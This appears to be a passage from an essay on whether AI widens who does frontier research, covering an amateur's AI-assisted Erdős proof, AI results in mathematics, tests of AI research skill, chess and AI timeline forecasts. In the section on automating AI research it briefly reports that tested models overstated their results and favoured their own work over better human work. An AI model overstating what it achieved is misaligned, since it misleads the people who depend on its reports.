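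Most proposed remedies would put more resources into careful reading. In *The Human Guarantee* (2026), an open letter, early-career geoscientists ask institutions to give researchers working time, compensation and career credit for reviewing. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest AI reviewers that check methods and claims, but are unsure whether these would focus attention on substance or cause new problems. Chesterman and Loy want universities to take a larger role in judging which research people can trust. That could help an unknown scientist whose work a university examines, but it would do little for someone outside universities if the judges focus mainly on their own colleagues. Formal mathematics can avoid this problem because software can check a proof regardless of who sent it.

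## Who does frontier work now: mathematics, AI research and chess

Mathematics needs no laboratory, and software can check its proofs, so if AI is releasing unused talent anywhere, it should be doing so there. In April 2026 an amateur with a chatbot solved a problem that specialists had failed to solve for 60 years, which looked like what Altman and others had predicted.

### One prompt

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website. Problem 1196 concerns *primitive sets*, sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The primes are one example, and {6, 10, 15} is another. Mathematicians score such a set by adding up 1/(*n* log *n*) for every number *n* in it.

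In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that a set made only of very large numbers can't score much above 1. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford had proved the best limit before April, about 1.399. He had worked on the problem for seven years, according to BBC Mundo's *El matemático que llevaba 7 años trabajando en descifrar un enigma*.

Liam Price, 23, has no formal training in mathematics and has not been to university (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*). On an idle Monday afternoon, he gave a 60-year-old Erdős problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro without knowing the problem's history, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*. A reader quotes his prompt in the online discussion *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. It asked for a creative and novel proof and told the model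 not to search the internet, but added no mathematics. After 80 minutes, the model gave an answer that looked right to Price.

Price sent the answer to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge. The two had been giving Erdős problems to ChatGPT since late 2025. Barreto saw that it was special and alerted experts. He also used software from the start-up Math Inc. to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

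Lichtman told Scientific American that the model's write-up was "quite poor" and that it took an expert to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, then shortened the proof and made its main idea clearer.

Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) explain that idea in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, whose eight authors include Price, Lichtman and Tao. They build a random chain of numbers that starts at 1, with each number a multiple of the one before. With the right probabilities, the chain passes through any large number *n* with a probability very close to 1/(*n* log *n*), which is also what *n* adds to a set's score. Each number in the chain divides all the larger ones, so the chain can include at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of hitting the set's members therefore add up to at most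 1, so the score of a set of large numbers can't be much higher than 1.

The probabilities come from a formula that number theorists use routinely, but nobody had applied it to this problem. According to Tao, the people who had looked at it "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". The method also settled three other open conjectures and gave a shorter proof of the main theorem of Lichtman's doctoral thesis.

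### Whose contribution mattered

Price's part was the easiest to replace. The consultancy Arb Research later ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem ten more times, again without internet search. Eight runs produced claimed proofs in 38 to 67 minutes, according to the forum on Bloom's page, *Erdős Problem #1196*. Anyone with the same subscription who entered the same question would probably have got one too.

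Other people were already working through the list of Erdős problems. By February, Google DeepMind had tried its own system on 700 of them, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* by the Stanford mathematician Shurui Liu (2026). Price therefore brought the result forward, perhaps by weeks or months, which is a small contribution under the definition used here.

Fewer people could have done what Barreto did. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, based on his July lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) notes that the Erdős site holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. No expert has volunteered to check many of them, and some submitters say they aren't qualified to do so themselves. A correct proof could easily go unread among them. Barreto knew enough number theory to see that this one was worth an expert's time, and experts already knew who he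 was.

Barreto is also the closest example here of a person with unused talent. Varsity, a Cambridge student newspaper, reports that he comes from a working-class immigrant family and was the first in it to attend university. He was reading new research in number theory at 17, but had been fairly average in school competitions. He failed his first-year exams at Cambridge while struggling with his mental health, then retook them and got a lower second. In December 2025 he solved an Erdős problem without AI. OpenAI, DeepMind and others approached him because of his later work with ChatGPT.

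AI helped Barreto, whom exams had ranked low, to win recognition. But he had got into Cambridge and could do original work before AI helped him, so he had already passed most of the barriers, as had the Irish artists who made good use of their grants.

Lichtman and Tao were the hardest to replace, because few people could have turned the model's text into a method that other mathematicians can use. Liu proposes that, in AI-assisted proofs generally, those who understand and explain a solution contribute more to human understanding than those who get it from the AI, and that both contribute far more than those who built the AI. The comparison with the AI's builders is doubtful here, since far more people could have typed Price's prompt than could have built GPT-5.4 Pro.

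In the later work, OpenAI's models contributed to the first proofs of all three other conjectures, although the human authors wrote and reviewed the final versions. In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), a post on his blog What's new that shares the paper's title, Tao wrote that AI had made finding and checking the proofs extremely fast, but that setting them in context remained slow and needed expert attention.

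The fresh approach in this case came from the model, so Tao's remark about the wrong turn doesn't show that outsiders benefit from not having learned the experts' habits. Price's lack of training did no harm, but it didn't help find the proof either.

### The results since April

On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought this number could grow only slightly faster than *n*, but the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics to find arrangements in which it grows faster than that. Liu reports that nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument. Others improved the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

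Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. OpenAI may therefore have found its disproof only shortly before a rival would have.

| Result in 2026 | Who posed the question | Who ran the AI | Who or what checked and explained the answer | Could the public use the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 1196 (April) | Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi, 1966 | Price | Lean; Barreto, Lichtman, Tao and others | Yes, by subscription |
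| Unit distances (May) | Erdős, 1946 | OpenAI | Nine mathematicians | No |
| Unique Games Conjecture (October) | Subhash Khot, 2002 | OpenAI | Lean | No |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic | Lean; a short explanatory note | Unclear |
| Invariant subspace problem (December) | Mathematicians of the mid-twentieth century | Anthropic | Proof checkers; Anthropic's researchers | No |

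In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with no human authors, produced by an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's results that month included a proof that L = BPL, which means that random choices give no extra power to programs with very little memory. They also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a slight improvement on the standard approximate methods is extremely hard to compute. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said its proof uses a completely new construction. That is more evidence against the view that AI models only interpolate between things people already know.

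People and software outside OpenAI still found faults in the manuscripts. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu and colleagues' checking program, which runs on a model OpenAI has released, found mistakes in all 11 manuscripts they list.

On 20 November Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how regularly the prime numbers are spread. He found it with Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short note. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster posted a heavily AI-assisted proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, addressing the version of the problem that carries a million-dollar prize. The September result that Friar described as solving the problem concerned an easier version, in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

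On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by Claude. Its counterexample settles an open question by showing that an operation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space need not map any smaller part of that space into itself. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* that an internal model found the argument.

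After April, an AI company or one of its employees ran the AI for every result in the table. People posed all the questions. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) makes the same point about its own list of results and argues that a human must still decide what is worth asking. But the questions in the table are between 24 and 167 years old, so AI could answer them without anyone thinking of a new one. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, counted 652 problems still open on the Erdős site in August. To contribute, someone good at asking questions would have to ask better ones than those already open.

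AI has also begun to help formulate problems. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined 32,944 mathematics papers posted online between March and August and found 1,712 whose authors said AI had made a substantive mathematical contribution. AI helped construct a proof in 1,225 of these papers but helped formulate a problem in only 146 (9%), and that share did not rise over the six months. At least until August, most mathematicians were still choosing their own problems.

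### Public and private models

Altman expects individuals to have more impact because they will all have powerful tools. In mathematics, the AI companies get to use the most powerful tools first. OpenAI announced ten results from its Astra model on 1 August, before it had released the model. By November, Liu was listing GPT-6 Astra among the models that ordinary users can run. Even a delay of a few months gives the companies the first try at each famous problem, and outsiders then work on what is left.

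Access to a model doesn't guarantee success either. In July Alpöge, a professional mathematician who worked for Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Anthropic had launched the model for general use in June, so any subscriber could have tried to find one.

Money also matters. Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom chose 68 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty and gave each of five AI systems up to $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. If Astra used its whole budget, each solution cost about $10,000. An amateur with a subscription can still get lucky, as Price did, but many of the easy problems have already been solved.

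People outside the companies can sometimes make up for this with better software. Liu and colleagues build programs that organise several copies of a model like a research group, with some copies proposing arguments and others checking them. One program, Pharos, used GPT-6 Astra to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture in algebraic geometry in 20 hours. The model had failed without Pharos, even with an expert guiding it. Pharos is open source, so anyone can use it, but its makers had close contact with research mathematics.

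Jin and colleagues found that papers with substantive AI use came from 744 universities, and that 84% of the authors appeared on only one such paper. But American and Chinese institutions accounted for about two-thirds of the authorship, and MIT, the University of Science and Technology of China, Stanford and Peking University had the most papers. Those institutions produce a lot of mathematics anyway, and Jin and colleagues don't compare these shares with the shares for all mathematics papers, so we can't tell from their data whether AI has made the field more concentrated.

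### What is left for mathematicians

In his lecture, Tao asked what mathematicians would be for if AI could do a good part of their problem-solving. He argued that after a proof is found, someone must still check it and write it up clearly, other mathematicians must use it in their own work, and eventually it should reach the textbooks in its best form. AI already speeds up finding and checking proofs. Tao expects proofs, once scarce, to accumulate faster than people can absorb them.

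Software can't do all the checking. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that someone must still ask whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended and whether the result is new. For example, critics disputed whether OpenAI's formal statement of its September Navier–Stokes result captured the problem, and an Erdős problem that AI solved in January turned out to have appeared in a 2012 Chinese team selection test.

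Tao expects AI to become much better at writing up proofs, but he worries that those proofs may be hard to learn from. Readers of a human-written proof can tell from the awkward passages where the difficulty lies, whereas AI can make the hard steps read as smoothly as the routine ones. He therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for solving a problem first and more for explaining and refereeing. He also proposes that mathematicians publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

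That rule would protect the field from proofs that nobody understands, but it would also reduce the number of people who can contribute. Price probably couldn't have published alone under it. AI may make proofs easier to get, but getting them accepted may become harder, because an amateur would need either an expert co-author or years of study under the rule, and experts' time gets scarcer as more people ask for it.

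Tao's argument would apply even if AI were good at mathematics, as would Heidari and Mohseni's argument about science in general. They argue that one purpose of science is for people to understand the world and to decide what to find out about it. They would let researchers delegate a task to AI only if people could still explain and challenge the result, and if accountable people still decided which questions matter. They answer the objection that AI might know what people want by saying that a perfect election forecast would not replace the vote.

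Whether people are needed depends on what counts as the result. AI can supply a theorem or a cure without them, but if the result is human understanding, people have to take part by definition. Patients waiting for a drug mostly care about the cure, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that doctors could use a treatment before anyone understood it. Understanding is a larger part of what people want from pure mathematics, where most theorems have no immediate use.

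The mathematician Po-Shen Loh gives a more practical reason to keep people involved, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). He thinks someone must steer AI towards human ends, and that doing so takes frontier research skills, which people keep only by doing frontier research. If so, the world needs some people to keep training as researchers, though not necessarily many.

### Testing AI on problems that people have already solved

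The best way to measure how often AI could replace a contribution is to test AI on results that people have reached but not published. The First Proof project does this in mathematics, with problems from working mathematicians who know the solutions but have never put them online. In its second round, as Tao describes, experts graded four AI systems on ten problems. The systems used models publicly available in late May. Seven of the problems received a good proof from at least one system, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars a problem. In Restrepo's model, that cost would limit what anyone pays a mathematician to prove such a result.

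If 70% were the true replacement rate, more than three times as many people would have to reach the frontier to keep the number whose contributions matter from falling. In the made-up example of 10,000 able people, cheap tools could multiply the number who reach the frontier by at most 2.5. But ten problems are a small sample, and they came from people who already had precise statements to prove. Deciding what to prove may have been the larger part of their contribution.

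AI did much worse when researchers asked it to invent a way to train AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to match a recent training method that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. By the standard used here, the contribution of the people who invented the method mattered, at least when they made it.

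*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, reports a similar outcome. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

A third test, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026), suggests why. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it expects of its staff. No model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. These are mostly failures of judgement, the ability Agrawal and colleagues expect to stay scarce.

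These tests cover few questions, and newer models may soon pass them, but the results fit the finding that agents speed up coding much more than they speed up product releases. Unlike a lemma, a new training method has no exact statement or proof that others can check, and each attempt to develop one costs money. The hopeful view is harder to defend because the tools are cheapest in mathematics, where AI already replaces a lot of the work. People still add more in AI research, but a newcomer with a good idea needs expensive computing to test it.

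### Chess

Chess players have had strong machines for longer than any other group of experts. In *Training with AI* (2023), Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka studied the spread of chess computers, which reached players at different times. They found that the computers helped people improve by substituting for human training partners, who were scarce in many places. This is some of the best evidence that a machine can replace part of what people get from living near experts. But these players already wanted to play chess, so the computers didn't have to get them interested, and those who trained on computers didn't learn to exploit typical human mistakes.

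For a time, amateurs with computers also succeeded at the top level of chess. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), former world champion Garry Kasparov describes a 2005 online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. Grandmasters with strong computers entered, but two American amateurs using three computers won. Kasparov credits their skill in guiding the machines. Price and Barreto, and the makers of programs such as Pharos, have had similar success.

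Teams of humans and computers had an edge over computers alone for perhaps ten or fifteen years. As chess programs improved, the human partner had less to add, and today a person who overrules the best programs will usually make their play worse. AI models are now improving much faster than chess programs did, so the equivalent period in mathematics could be shorter.

People still play chess, and strong players come from more places than before. India had no grandmasters until 1988 and had more than 80 by 2024, when the 18-year-old Gukesh Dommaraju became world champion. Computers helped, as did the internet, sponsorship and the example of earlier Indian champions. More people can now become excellent at chess, but none of them can find better moves than a program on a phone.

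Chess players still matter because the public wants to watch people compete. Mathematicians might also still matter if universities and governments agree with Tao that human understanding is worth paying for. An equivalent is harder to see in engineering or medicine, where people mainly want the product or treatment to work.

### Training takes longer than the forecasts

Inventors peak at around 40 or a little later, so childhood exposure takes about 30 years to produce its best results. Many forecasters expect AI to match top researchers long before then. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in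 July, expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years.

The table compares these dates with the careers of people of different ages and shows what happens if the forecast is ten years too early.

| Age in 2026 | Year they turn 40 | Age if AI matches top researchers in 2027 | Age if it takes until 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2056 | 11 | 21 |
| 18 | 2048 | 19 | 29 |
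| 23 | 2043 | 24 | 34 |
| 35 | 2031 | 36 | 46 |

Even with the ten-year delay, only the 35-year-old would reach 40 before AI caught up. Cheap tools for adults who are already trained could therefore produce results in time. Programmes for children would mostly produce results afterwards, although Bell and colleagues' results suggest that they would do far more for invention if people went on inventing. Some people do important work much earlier than 40, especially in mathematics, and laboratory sciences may take longer to automate, but neither makes much difference for a ten-year-old.

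The forecasts could be wrong by more than ten years. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The project also changed its dates substantially in a short time. Previously, the project author who expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In Epoch AI's tests from the same autumn, models lacked the judgement a top researcher needs, which is a reason to expect a longer wait.

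Recent predictions about mathematics have more often been too cautious than too optimistic. Early in 2026, Barreto told Varsity that the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, would need a fundamentally new kind of AI. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis later that year. In May, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told Castelvecchi that current models couldn't write a 100-page proof. In August, Alpöge posted a 108-page manuscript that an internal version of Claude had produced under his direction.

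The forecasts may themselves keep people out of research. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that many younger mathematicians now wonder whether a career in the subject makes sense, and calls Tsimerman's confident prediction irresponsible for that reason. Bell and colleagues' career model implies that expecting lower pay would deter people even if the forecasts are wrong. If able students leave and AI then stalls, the field will lack people with frontier skills for the ten years or more it takes to train new ones. If they stay and the forecasts come true, they will have spent some years on mathematics that a machine could have done.
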